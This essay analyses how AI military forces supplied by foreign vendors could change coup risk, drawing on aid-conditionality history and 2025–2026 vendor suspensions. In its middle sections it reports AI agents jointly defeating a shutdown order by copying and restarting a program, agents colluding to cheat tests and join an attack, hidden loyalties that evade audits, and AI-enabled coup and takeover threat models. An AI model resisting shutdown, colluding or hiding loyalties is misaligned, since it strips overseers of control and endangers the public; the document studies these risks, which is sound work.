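The ban and its exceptions remain in place, but American officials put less weight on democracy than they did in the 1990s. Brewer attributes this partly to the growing influence of China, Russia and other rivals, which makes officials reluctant to lose a partner. Brewer argues that isolating a junta makes sense while the coup might still be reversed, but that once the junta is secure, the United States should negotiate directly, offer specific rewards for progress towards elections and be ready to make concessions.

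This is reasonable advice for dealing with a single junta, but if plotters elsewhere come to expect that Washington will negotiate once they are secure, they have a reason to secure their position as quickly as possible. Brewer recognises that concessions may encourage future coups, and thinks American influence is strongest before a coup, when an elected government is beginning to undermine democracy.

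In September 2026, the Trump administration shifted some military aid to governments closer to it politically. The State Department told Congress that Colombia, Ecuador, Panama and Peru would get $52 million of Foreign Military Financing that had been meant for Iraq, Tunisia and two European countries, North Macedonia and Slovakia. Lee (2026), in *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast*, describes the change as support for conservative-leaning governments in a region where the administration wants to fight drug trafficking and illegal immigration.

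The sum is less than 1% of that year's Foreign Military Financing, and none of the countries gaining money had just had a coup. The decision matters more as a signal, because if governments come to believe that aid depends on political agreement with Washington, a future junta may offer help with migration or drugs instead of an election. Tunisia already shows that a country can lose aid for reasons that have little to do with democracy. Its president seized extra powers in 2021, in what Brewer classifies as a self-coup, which the American ban does not cover. The country lost this money five years later, when the administration shifted its priorities to the Americas.

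### Why the pattern weakened

Elections often followed the coups of 1991 to 2010, but this pattern seems specific to that period. Western donors could then offer more than anyone else, and they no longer needed friendly juntas as allies against the Soviet Union. Juntas in the Sahel have since found another patron, and the United States again has rivals whose influence it wants to limit. The situation now resembles the Cold War, when donors often tolerated coup-makers who were useful to them.

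Thyne and colleagues found tentative evidence that a coup leader's survival depended most on the reactions of individual governments during the Cold War and on those of international organisations afterwards. If great powers are competing for clients again, support from one of them may once more outweigh suspension by a regional organisation.

A junta that needs Western money and has no good alternative should still respond to a believable offer. Gabon's 2025 vote is consistent with this, though it is only one case. The argument would be weaker if juntas without a rival patron also stayed in power for years despite a firm cut in aid, or if juntas with generous Russian support began to hand over power as quickly as juntas did in the 1990s.

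## AI forces trained by a foreign vendor

A government that distrusts its officers may soon be able to get military skill from AI instead. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) argues that China's leader, Xi Jinping, is already trying this. Xi has removed five of the six people he appointed to the top military commission in 2022, while the army invests heavily in AI for planning and targeting. Lim reads both as attempts to control an army whose competence Xi does not fully trust. China can build such systems itself, but most countries would have to buy them abroad. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

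Savage and Caverley found a doubling of coup risk in countries that sent officers abroad for training, but that figure does not automatically apply to a country that buys software. Their explanation is more useful here because each of its premises may or may not hold for an AI force, independently of the others, though any conclusion about which ones hold is an inference.

### Three dangers

An AI force could help bring down a government in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing against the others.

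The people who command the force could use it for a coup. This is the closest equivalent to the cases Savage and Caverley studied, unless a president gives the orders to extend his own powers, which would be a self-coup.

The AI systems could also act against the government without orders from anyone. Coup researchers would then have to decide whether an AI system can count as a member of the state's elite.

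Finally, the vendor or its home government could turn the force against the government that bought it. This would count as a coup if they let local officers use the force, as in Iran in 1953, but not if they used it themselves, as in Uganda in 1979. Coup statistics could therefore miss some of the most important cases.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, point out that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can stay fully controllable by a faction or a provider after the lawful government has lost control of them. A test showing that the systems obey their operator reduces the worry that they will act without orders, but not the worry that the operator will use them in a coup, which requires that same obedience.

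*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber-attack on an automated army could disable it or even give the attacker control of it. The attacker might work for a foreign enemy, for domestic plotters or independently.

### Soldiers who can refuse

Coups have always needed people to carry them out, and people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. The report concerns AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to him alone would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues think that heads of state, military officials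 and AI company leaders are most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

The idea predates current AI. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) suggested that a ruler who could automate repression cheaply would have less reason to reward the supporters who keep him in power.

Obedient machines would affect popular uprisings as well as coups. According to *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), an army can be disloyal to a dictator by overthrowing him or by failing to defend him against a revolt. A force that always obeyed him would do neither, so protesters could no longer hope that it would stand aside, as Tunisia's army did in 2011. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could allow this kind of human disobedience, and suggests that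 each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons.

Davidson and colleagues are convincing about the day of the coup but less so about the months before it, when people would still have to install, arm, repair and refuel the machines, and some of them might notice a plot or sabotage it. However, an army could become vulnerable well before it had replaced most of its soldiers. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

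They also worry about exclusive access, meaning that only a few people would have certain AI capabilities. Those people could use them to plan a coup, look for gaps in the constitution or hack weapons the army already uses. A country that buys its AI from abroad would probably face this problem from the start, since the vendor could keep a stronger model than the one it sells.

### One country, three options

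A hypothetical country has an elected president, a weak defence ministry and an insurgency in the north. Its government wants a more capable army and has three options.

A government can send 200 officers to foreign staff colleges. It can buy a home-run force, an AI force whose weights it stores and runs on its own computers. Or it can buy a hosted force, whose drones and command posts are in the country but whose models run on the vendor's computers abroad.

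A force the government runs itself would probably be less capable than the hosted one, because leading developers seldom hand over the weights of their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. The model was tested on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap is real but narrowing. Hacking is only one military skill, so the test is a rough guide to how much capability a government would give up by running its own force.

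The table shows how the premises of the human-capital argument fare under each option. The entries for the two AI forces are inferences.

| Premise | Officers trained abroad | Home-run AI force | Hosted AI force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The skill belongs to the army | Holds | Depends on who holds the weights and keys | Fails, because the vendor keeps the skill |
| The government cannot divert it to coup-proofing | Mostly holds | Fails | Depends on the contract |
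| Prestige and trust help plotters | Holds | Fails for the AI units, holds for the people who control them | Same as for the home-run force |
| Skilled plotters are hard to replace | Holds in some cases | Fails for the model, may hold for its engineers | Protects the vendor instead |
| Training can give the army aims of its own | Disputed | Depends on who trained the model and who can alter it | Depends on the vendor |

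### Who holds the skill

An officer takes his skill with him wherever he goes, whereas an AI force's skill is stored in a file containing its weights. In practice, that skill belongs to whoever can run the file and give the systems orders, which requires the right access keys.

If the army holds the weights and keys of a domestically run force, the human-capital argument applies more strongly than it does to officers, because a general could copy the model into as many units as he had hardware for, which he cannot do with a trained officer. If the defence ministry holds the keys, the army has the machines but not the skill. Much therefore depends on who the country decides should hold the keys, whatever the vendor's contract provides.

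The running example shows how much the keys could matter. Suppose the AI force gives plotters in the army the same 0.6 chance of success that training did, compared with 0.3 without it. If the ministry has a 0.7 chance of locking the plotters out in time, their overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39. An attempt is then worth 0.39 × 0.8, or about 0.31, well below the 0.45 value they place on the status quo. But soldiers can seize a data centre and its staff, as they once seized radio stations, so a ministry that keeps its keys in one lightly guarded building may have a much lower chance of locking plotters out.

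Moving the keys away from the army also makes a self-coup easier. One critic of *AI-Enabled Coups* suggested, as a deliberately cynical possibility, that leaders who fear such coups might install their own allies to supervise AI companies. A president could use the same fear to take sole control of the keys. Dividing the keys among people who answer to different institutions is probably safer.

When the vendor hosts the AI force, the army never acquires the skill itself, and plotters could use the force only while the vendor continued the service. This weakens the link between foreign training and military coups, but it gives the vendor part of the state's capacity for violence. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that worries about civilian control assume the military has the tools of large-scale violence, but that newer technology has created means of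 coercion outside the military. A hosted force would be an extreme case, since neither the generals nor the ministers would fully control it.

Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that a state can keep a person in the chain of approval and still lose control, because the supplier's model may determine which options that person sees. They want the state to control which version of a model runs, when the system refuses a task, what the logs record and who gives final approval. Their design is conceptual, and they have not tested it on a working force.

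### Copies that watch the army

Savage and Caverley argued that a president cannot transfer an officer's skill to the presidential guard. He could easily transfer the skill of the home-run force, because the same model that plans operations against the insurgents could read officers' messages, track unusual fuel requests or advise the guard on defending the palace. An AI model is therefore much more fungible than a foreign-trained officer. If copies of the model exposed a third of all plots before they began, they would protect the president as well as the informers and rival units did in the earlier example.

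The hosted force could do the same work if the contract allowed it, but a vendor may forbid the use of its models for domestic surveillance. The vendor might also see everything its models collected about the army, including which generals the government distrusted.

Surveillance could damage the force as well as protect the president. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI systems that plan from their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Systems that rely on cameras and other sensors are much less exposed to this problem. In about 57,000 articles from the Chinese army's official newspaper, Lim found well over a hundred that discussed AI alongside honest data, but none that connected false reports to the purges. The editors may have seen the connection and been unable to print it. This suggests that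 coup-proofing would still make an army perform badly even if it used AI, though it is not evidence that China's systems have failed.

Splitting an army into rival forces helps prevent coups when the units are human, because their officers have different loyalties. It does not offer this protection when two AI units run the same model and are controlled with the same keys.

Sahoo and Shenk show how such a division can fail. They describe five AI agents that run a military computer network, each with its own permissions. The government orders a dangerous AI program to stop. One agent classifies the program as critical and creates a standby copy, which the order does not cover because it was created later. Another agent, whose job is to keep critical services running, then starts the copy. Both agents follow the rules, and neither could have restarted the program alone.

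The agents can also defeat the order in a second way. A planning agent marks the program as critical, and a cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order as missing from the list of authorised people, which voids the order. A continuity agent then restarts the program. Of the 31 possible combinations of the five agents, ten can defeat the order. An inspector who checked the agents one at a time, starting from normal conditions, would find no way to defeat it.

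Dividing the permissions among more agents does not help, because together they can still do whatever one agent with all the permissions could do. A rule barring an agent from requesting a restart if it created the conditions for that restart would help, but might not be enough. Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one imagined network, so their result shows what can happen under a given set of rules, not how often it would happen. It suggests that a government should test its AI units together. Real counterbalancing would probably also require models from different developers, with different people controlling access to each.

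### When every unit is a copy

Prestige and trust help human plotters because other commanders are trying to judge which side will win. War on the Rocks cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who found that successful coups depend less on firepower than on "setting and coordinating expectations and making facts." AI units that followed whoever held valid keys would not act on such expectations, so a plotter with those keys would not need popularity, a persuasive radio broadcast or the prestige of foreign training.

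Using copies of one AI model across units also changes the odds that they join a coup. Suppose five battalions are stationed around the capital, and each has a 50% chance of joining, independently of the others. All five would join only about 3% of the time, but at least one would join about 97% of the time. Now suppose the five are AI units that run the same model and always respond alike. All five would join half the time, and otherwise none would. Copies therefore help a plotter who needs the whole garrison, but make it harder for one who needs only a single unit to get started.

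Some evidence suggests that copies can act together without orders. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But assuming that copies always respond alike goes too far, because they may receive different information and reach different decisions.

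Trust would still matter among the people who control the force. If three officials each hold part of the key and each has a 30% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all three join is 2.7% if they decide independently. They might not, since one could threaten or persuade the others. A plotter would then need the same trust and discretion that Guinea's German-speaking officers had, but among far fewer people.

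Most armies would keep human units alongside AI ones for years. If a human battalion commander heard that the AI units had joined the plotters, he might join too, even if he preferred the government. An AI force could therefore decide a coup without firing, much as an admired officer can.

### Punishing, retraining and replacing the force

A government has less reason to be lenient with an AI model than Thailand's had with the Young Turks, because the model has no classmates in the army who would resent its removal. The government can delete one version and install another. Ordinary punishment would probably achieve nothing, since the model has no pension or career to lose. The government would have to rely on retraining, replacement and limits on what the model can do.

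With the home-run force, the ministry could do all this without the vendor if it had the computers and the engineers. It can train the model to refuse to attack the government, but a plotter who holds the weights can train that refusal away. Keeping the weights at home therefore protects a country from its vendor but increases the danger from whoever guards them.

Engineers who maintain an AI force may come to pose a coup risk similar to that of foreign-trained officers. A poor country might have only a few dozen people able to retrain and repair its AI force, and the vendor would probably have taught them. They would have rare skills and foreign contacts, they would know one another well, and the government could not easily dismiss them. This is the original human-capital argument applied to a much smaller group. The engineers may lack troops of their own, but they could give technical help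 to a general planning a coup that he could not get elsewhere.

Only the vendor can retrain the hosted force's model. Wei and Shu recommend that states keep the right to stay on a version they have tested, return to an earlier one or switch to another supplier's model. They also recommend a fallback that works without an outside model, though less well. These terms would give a government a remedy short of abandoning the force. If finding another supplier takes a year and the insurgents are advancing, the government may have to overlook conduct by the vendor that it would otherwise punish, so the vendor would have the protection that scarce skills give officers.

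### Where the motives come from

Mali's 2012 mutiny showed that foreign courses are only one influence on an officer, alongside others such as family in the north and unpaid wages. An AI model has no family or wages, and its developers shape its aims directly through training, though they may not get the result they intended.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between open and hidden loyalty. A president might openly commission a force that puts his commands above the law, but anyone who could read its instructions would at least see this. A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the government while favouring someone else. They think company leaders pose the greatest risk of creating hidden loyalties, although government officials or foreign powers might also do so. One compromised model could affect every unit derived from it.

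Experiments suggest that a buyer would struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had given a secret loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models seldom detected it, and they did only somewhat better when they knew whom the model was meant to favour. Checks of the training data reliably identified the examples planted to create the loyalty.

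This applies to both AI options, because a government can hold a model's weights without knowing everything the model was trained to do. Running the force at home therefore prevents the vendor from changing it after delivery, but does not protect against changes made before. A contract that let the buyer's experts inspect the training data would probably protect the force better than one that only let them test the finished product. Researchers created the hidden loyalties for the experiment, so it cannot show how common such loyalties are in models on sale, or whether any of those models have them.

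A plotter who relied on an AI force would face the same uncertainty. According to one reply to critics in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a coup leader has to trust his AI systems because most of the people who could supervise them would oppose him. If the systems had aims of their own, he would have removed the humans best placed to stop them. A coup by the people who command an AI force could therefore end with the AI systems seizing power. The risk may deter careful plotters, but coup-makers often misjudge their chances.

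### Teaching a model to respect lawful authority

Vendors could try to train AI forces to refuse to take part in a coup. The record with human soldiers gives limited grounds for confidence. The Liberian soldiers' support for human rights weakened under pressure, and IMET is associated with coups even though it teaches civilian control.

Training a model directly could work better than training soldiers. A developer can test the same model in thousands of simulated crises, while researchers can seldom learn what a few hundred officers would do in one. Every unit can receive the full lesson, whereas in Liberia the money ran out before the last recruits had received it. The lesson should also last as long as nobody alters the weights. Two of the pressures that lead officers to disregard what they learned would be absent, because a model has no promotion to seek and no regiment to hold together.

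The available measurements cover compliance with the laws of war, not coups. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested AI models on military decisions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of cases, while Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, complied in 31%. The most common violations were disproportionate force and attacks on protected sites. How often a model refused tasks did not reliably predict how lawfully it acted on the tasks it accepted. Stronger models have since appeared, but the gap between large and small models matters for an army whose drones must run their own models when they lose contact with headquarters. A hosted force's drones might then follow the law much less reliably than the model in its data centre.

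An AI force's respect for rules can also help coup plotters keep power. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models refuse to help users evade even unjust or illegitimate rules. A force with the same habit might resist the plotters at first, then enforce their decrees once they controlled the ministries that issue the rules.

Training an AI force directly could have worse results than training officers because every copy of the model would share any error. Officers misunderstand lessons in different ways, and some will ignore a bad order. Plotters who controlled the army's network might also feed the model false information, such as that the president had resigned or that the soldiers defending him were attempting a coup. A colonel in the capital could check by looking out of the window or telephoning a friend in parliament. An AI force would need several independent ways to confirm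 who was in charge, and plotters would try to block or fake all of them.

Critics of *AI-Enabled Coups* disagreed about how firmly developers should fix a model's values. One proposed that developers should never build a version that simply follows orders, so that plotters would have no such version to steal. A reply accepted this as plausible. Another critic objected that if a model's values are hard to change, they will also be hard to correct if they turn out to be bad. If an army's model resisted all retraining, plotters would find it hard to corrupt, but a newly elected government could not correct it either. If the model instead accepted retraining from the lawful government, it would need a way to identify that government.

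Human officers already find it hard to decide whom to obey when a president cancels an election and the courts have not yet ruled. A foreign vendor would have to settle that question in advance for a constitution it did not write, or send an update when power changed hands. By sending an update, the vendor would in effect be deciding which government to recognise. The United States took months to apply its restriction on aid after coups to Niger in 2023, whereas an AI force would need an answer on the night of the coup.

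## A foreign vendor's conditions on an AI force

After the Cold War, donors cut aid when soldiers seized power and offered to restore it once the country had held elections. A vendor that supplies an AI force could also set conditions, and so could the vendor's home government. Their main advantage over donors would be speed, because a vendor that runs the models on its own computers could stop the force while the coup was still under way. No vendor is known to have done this. But companies and governments restricted or suspended such services for other reasons in 2025 and 2026, and those cases give some idea of how fast a supplier can act and how customers respond.

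### Four kinds of condition

Terms of use are contractual limits on what a customer may do with a product, but the product usually keeps working if the customer ignores them. The American company Anthropic's terms banned the US military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used its models. Such terms would probably not stop a general who is willing to violate his country's constitution.

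Trained refusals occur when a model declines a task because its developer trained it to. They don't depend on anyone noticing a coup or making a decision while it happens. But they also block lawful work, so customers ask vendors to loosen them. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Plotters inside a defence ministry could ask for a similar change months before a coup and give an innocent reason.

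Remote suspension is a supplier's power to stop a delivered system or service from a distance. For a hosted force, this could be as simple as closing an account. Export rules are laws in the vendor's home state that govern what foreigners may receive, and they can end a service that both the vendor and the buyer want to continue.

| Condition | When it takes effect | Who decides | What the user loses |
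| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid conditionality | Weeks or months after a coup | The donor government | Money and some military aid |
| Terms of use | After someone discovers a breach | The vendor, and perhaps a court | Possibly the contract |
| Trained refusals | When a user gives the order | The developer, in advance | Only the refused task |
| Remote suspension | Soon after the decision | The vendor | Part or all of the force |
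| Export rules | Within hours of an order | The vendor's home government | The models named in the order |

If a vendor suspends a country's AI force, the country could be exposed to insurgents the same day. That makes suspension a stronger threat than an aid cut but a less believable one, because the vendor may hesitate to leave a whole population undefended to stop a few plotters.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

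In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud service to store data from Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August and noted that its standard terms prohibited this use. About seven weeks after the Guardian's report, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence for parts of it. The company had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

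The unit apparently moved the data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the article, before Microsoft acted, according to Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Israeli military did not comment.

Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' content, so it searched its own business records and relied partly on journalists' reporting. A vendor bound by the same promise would learn of a coup from the news and then have to work out whether its systems were involved, and on which side. A careful review can reasonably take seven weeks, but most coups are over within days.

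### American intelligence for Ukraine

In early March 2025 the United States paused the intelligence sharing that had helped Ukrainian forces target Russian troops, as Superville and Klepper reported in *Trump administration pauses flow of intelligence to Ukraine*. Ukrainian forces also lost access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought, including images from the company Maxar. A US agency confirmed this to Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues (2025), who reported it in *Russia conducts another massive aerial attack on Ukraine overnight*.

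Maxar said that the US government had suspended the Ukrainian accounts in one American programme and that its other customer programmes were unchanged, according to Arab News. Washington could easily end this access because the US government was paying for it. It would have needed an export order or the company's cooperation to cut off a country that paid for its own images.

The pause was also selective. Starlink, the satellite internet service Ukrainian troops use to communicate, stayed on, and officials said Washington was not withholding information Ukraine needed to defend itself, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing*. On 11 March, after Ukraine signalled that it was open to a 30-day ceasefire, the United States resumed intelligence sharing and military aid, according to Carleton University.

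Of the recent cases, this one is closest to aid conditionality, because the United States withdrew intelligence, the recipient made a concession and the United States restored it, all within about a week. Nobody can tell how much the loss of intelligence contributed to the concession, since the United States had also stopped military aid. The pressure also concerned how an elected government conducted a war in defense against an invasion.

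### Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US government stopped using a domestic AI vendor, Anthropic, after objecting to its conditions. In late 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk", a legal designation that lets the department exclude a supplier.

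Even the US military could not drop a vendor overnight, and Trump allowed up to six months for the change. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offered to keep supplying the company's models at nominal cost in the meantime.

Part of the department's case was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, as a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model that the department had deployed. It could not update one either, because changing a model meant training a new version, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for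 its public criticism.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld, two to one, the exclusion of Claude under a different and broader law. The majority answered the point about the switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas had made the same point at the hearing, saying that the model everyone would need in three months mattered as much as the current one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.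 United States Department of War*.

A vendor that delivers a fixed model cannot stop a coup in progress, but it can refuse to give the junta the next version. Its influence resembles a supplier's control over helicopter parts, and grows as the old equipment becomes outdated. If AI keeps improving quickly, a junta with last year's model could soon be at a disadvantage against a well-supplied enemy, though perhaps not against its own unarmed citizens.

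The case also suggests that vendors' conditions will bind weak buyers more than strong ones. The US government could threaten to exclude Anthropic and choose among several other American suppliers. A small country that depends on one foreign vendor cannot make a comparable threat. Poor governments likewise found it hardest to resist conditions on aid.

### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company withdrew both models from everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The order was the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

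In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had issued the directive because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic complied but objected that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. By the end of June the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic restored both models worldwide on 1 July with new safeguards, according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

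The order contained no accusation against customers, and no concession from them could end it. They could still use Anthropic's other models, but that helps an office more than an army that has tested its drones with one particular version.

The legal basis for such orders is unsettled. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American computers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such remote access. The government has since finalised a "voluntary" framework for advanced models without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.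 A foreign defence ministry therefore cannot easily find out in advance when Washington would cut it off. Neither can anyone plotting against the ministry, so the rules are unlikely to deter them.

### When the threat of suspension deters a coup

Suppose an AI force raises the plotters' chance of success to 0.9, because they no longer have to win over battalion commanders. As in the earlier examples, they value success at 0.8 and the status quo at 0.45. An attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.45, so they go ahead.

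Now let *p* be the probability that the vendor suspends the force in time and so defeats the coup. The plotters hold back if

(1 − *p*) × 0.9 × 0.8 < 0.45.

This is true when *p* is above 0.375, so the chance of suspension must be more than 37.5% to deter the plotters. An aid cut after the coup would deter them only if they were certain it would reduce the value of success from 0.8 to below 0.5.

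The 37.5% threshold is harder to reach than it sounds, because the vendor has to realise that plotters are using the force, decide to stop it, and cut it off before they win. If each step independently has a 70% chance of success, all three succeed only 34.3% of the time. The attempt is then worth about 0.47 to the plotters, and they go ahead. In the recent cases, the decision was the slowest step. Anthropic needed only hours to withdraw two models, but Microsoft needed weeks to decide what to do about one customer.

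Suspension may also fail to defeat the coup. If the plotters would still have a 0.3 chance of success with human troops alone, an attempt is worth 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6*p*), and the prospect of suspension deters them only if its probability is above about 56%.

Whether suspension works also depends on the drones' design. Plotters might cut the force's link to the vendor before the order to stop arrives. If the drones then continue on smaller onboard models, suspension achieves little. The vendor could instead build drones that stop unless they receive fresh permission every hour, but a foreign enemy could then disarm the country by jamming its communications.

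### Two claimants to one government

The calculation assumes that the vendor can tell a coup from lawful government. The vendor may be unable to do so if, for example, parliament votes to remove the president, the president dissolves parliament the same evening, and each orders the vendor to ignore the other.

Here the vendor has no neutral option. If it keeps serving whoever holds the access keys, it helps the president. If it stops the force, it helps whichever side has more human soldiers. If it asks its own government, foreign diplomats choose the winner. In 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as the country's president while Nicolás Maduro kept control of the army. An American vendor with a contract in Venezuela might have had to take orders from Guaidó.

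The least harmful choice may be to let the force keep defending the borders but have it refuse any new order to act inside the capital. This still favours whoever already occupies the government buildings, though less than if the force obeyed all their orders.

Plotters also have a reason to create such confusion. If they think suspension is 50% likely, an attempt is worth 0.36 and they do nothing. If a friendly judge declares their action lawful and that lowers the likelihood to 30%, the attempt is worth about 0.50 and they go ahead. Court approval helped make American officials hesitate over Honduras in 2009, and it might make a vendor hesitate too.

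### An elected president cancels elections

A condition against coups would not cover a president who cancels an election, because nobody is trying to remove the executive. The vendor could add a condition against such self-coups. The vendor would have more time to act than in a coup, since a president who wants to stay in office usually reveals this over weeks, and courts may have ruled by then.

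Deciding how much to suspend is harder. If the country is fighting an insurgency, stopping the whole force would leave villagers in the north less protected because of what the president did in the capital. Microsoft set a better example in Israel, where it disabled particular services and continued others. A vendor could stop its models from helping to monitor opponents or control crowds while continuing to support units at the front.

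Even a limited suspension could cause a coup. Suppose that officers have a 0.3 chance of overthrowing the president while the AI force protects him and a 0.6 chance when it does not. If the status quo is worth 0.45 to them, and the suspension raises the value of an attempt from 0.24 to 0.48, they now do better by attempting a coup. A vendor that meant to defend an election would have given soldiers a reason to seize power, and they might not hold the election either.

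### A home government that favours the plotters

The US government kept working with the officers behind the coups in South Vietnam in 1963 and Egypt in 2013. A vendor's home government might likewise prefer the plotters to the president they want to remove.

Plotters who control the AI force then have less to fear from the switch. Suppose that suspension would succeed 70% of the time if the home government allowed it, and that plotters see an even chance that the government will refuse. The probability of suspension falls to 35%, just below the threshold, and an attempt is worth about 0.47. Plotters would therefore benefit from sounding out foreign officials first, and even an ambiguous answer might be enough to encourage an attempt.

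If the AI force is loyal to the president instead, the switch can help plotters remove him. Suppose he has replaced most of his soldiers with the force, so that a coup has a 10% chance of success while the force is working and a 90% chance if it stops. Plotters would normally never try. But an attempt is worth more to them than the status quo once they believe the vendor's government is more than about 58% likely to suspend the force on their behalf. A president who relies more on a hosted force for protection therefore depends more on the vendor's home government for his survival.

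### Open-weight models as a rival patron

A buyer can avoid these conditions by running an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The US framework excludes open models, including strong Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

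An open-weight model can serve plotters as a rival patron does when its support keeps a junta in power after Western donors withdraw. The effect depends on how good the replacement is. If it gives the plotters a 0.7 chance of success after the vendor suspends its own model, an attempt is worth at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and even certain suspension would not deter them. If it gives them a 0.5 chance, suspension can deter them only if it is more than about 84% likely. The threat of suspension stops working once the replacement gives them more than about a 0.56 chance of success.

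Open-weight models were weaker than the best American ones in the hacking test described earlier, though the gap was narrowing. But plotters only need a model that is better than whatever defends the palace, and such a model may not be hard to find if the vendor has just suspended the palace's model too.

Switching takes preparation, however. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. An army that had never tested an open-weight model on its drones could hardly install one in the middle of a coup, and testing one beforehand might give the plot away. The suspension threat should therefore work best against hurried or improvised coups, and worst against a defence ministry that keeps a tested replacement ready. Any prudent ministry would keep one for innocent reasons after what happened in June 2026.

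Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious one, but withholding them slows the next purchase without stopping a force that already has them.

### Who may hold the switch

The main objection to a vendor's switch is that a switch that can stop a coup can also disarm or unseat a lawful government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer, who had backed the government in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that an army faces too much uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

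The episode also shows that a vendor can create this fear just by asking a question. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the January 2026 capture of Maduro. Anthropic assured the department that it had no objection. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael still wrote that the question had raised concern that the company might disable its software. He also complained that an exception Anthropic had offered would require the department to call the company for permission in real time.

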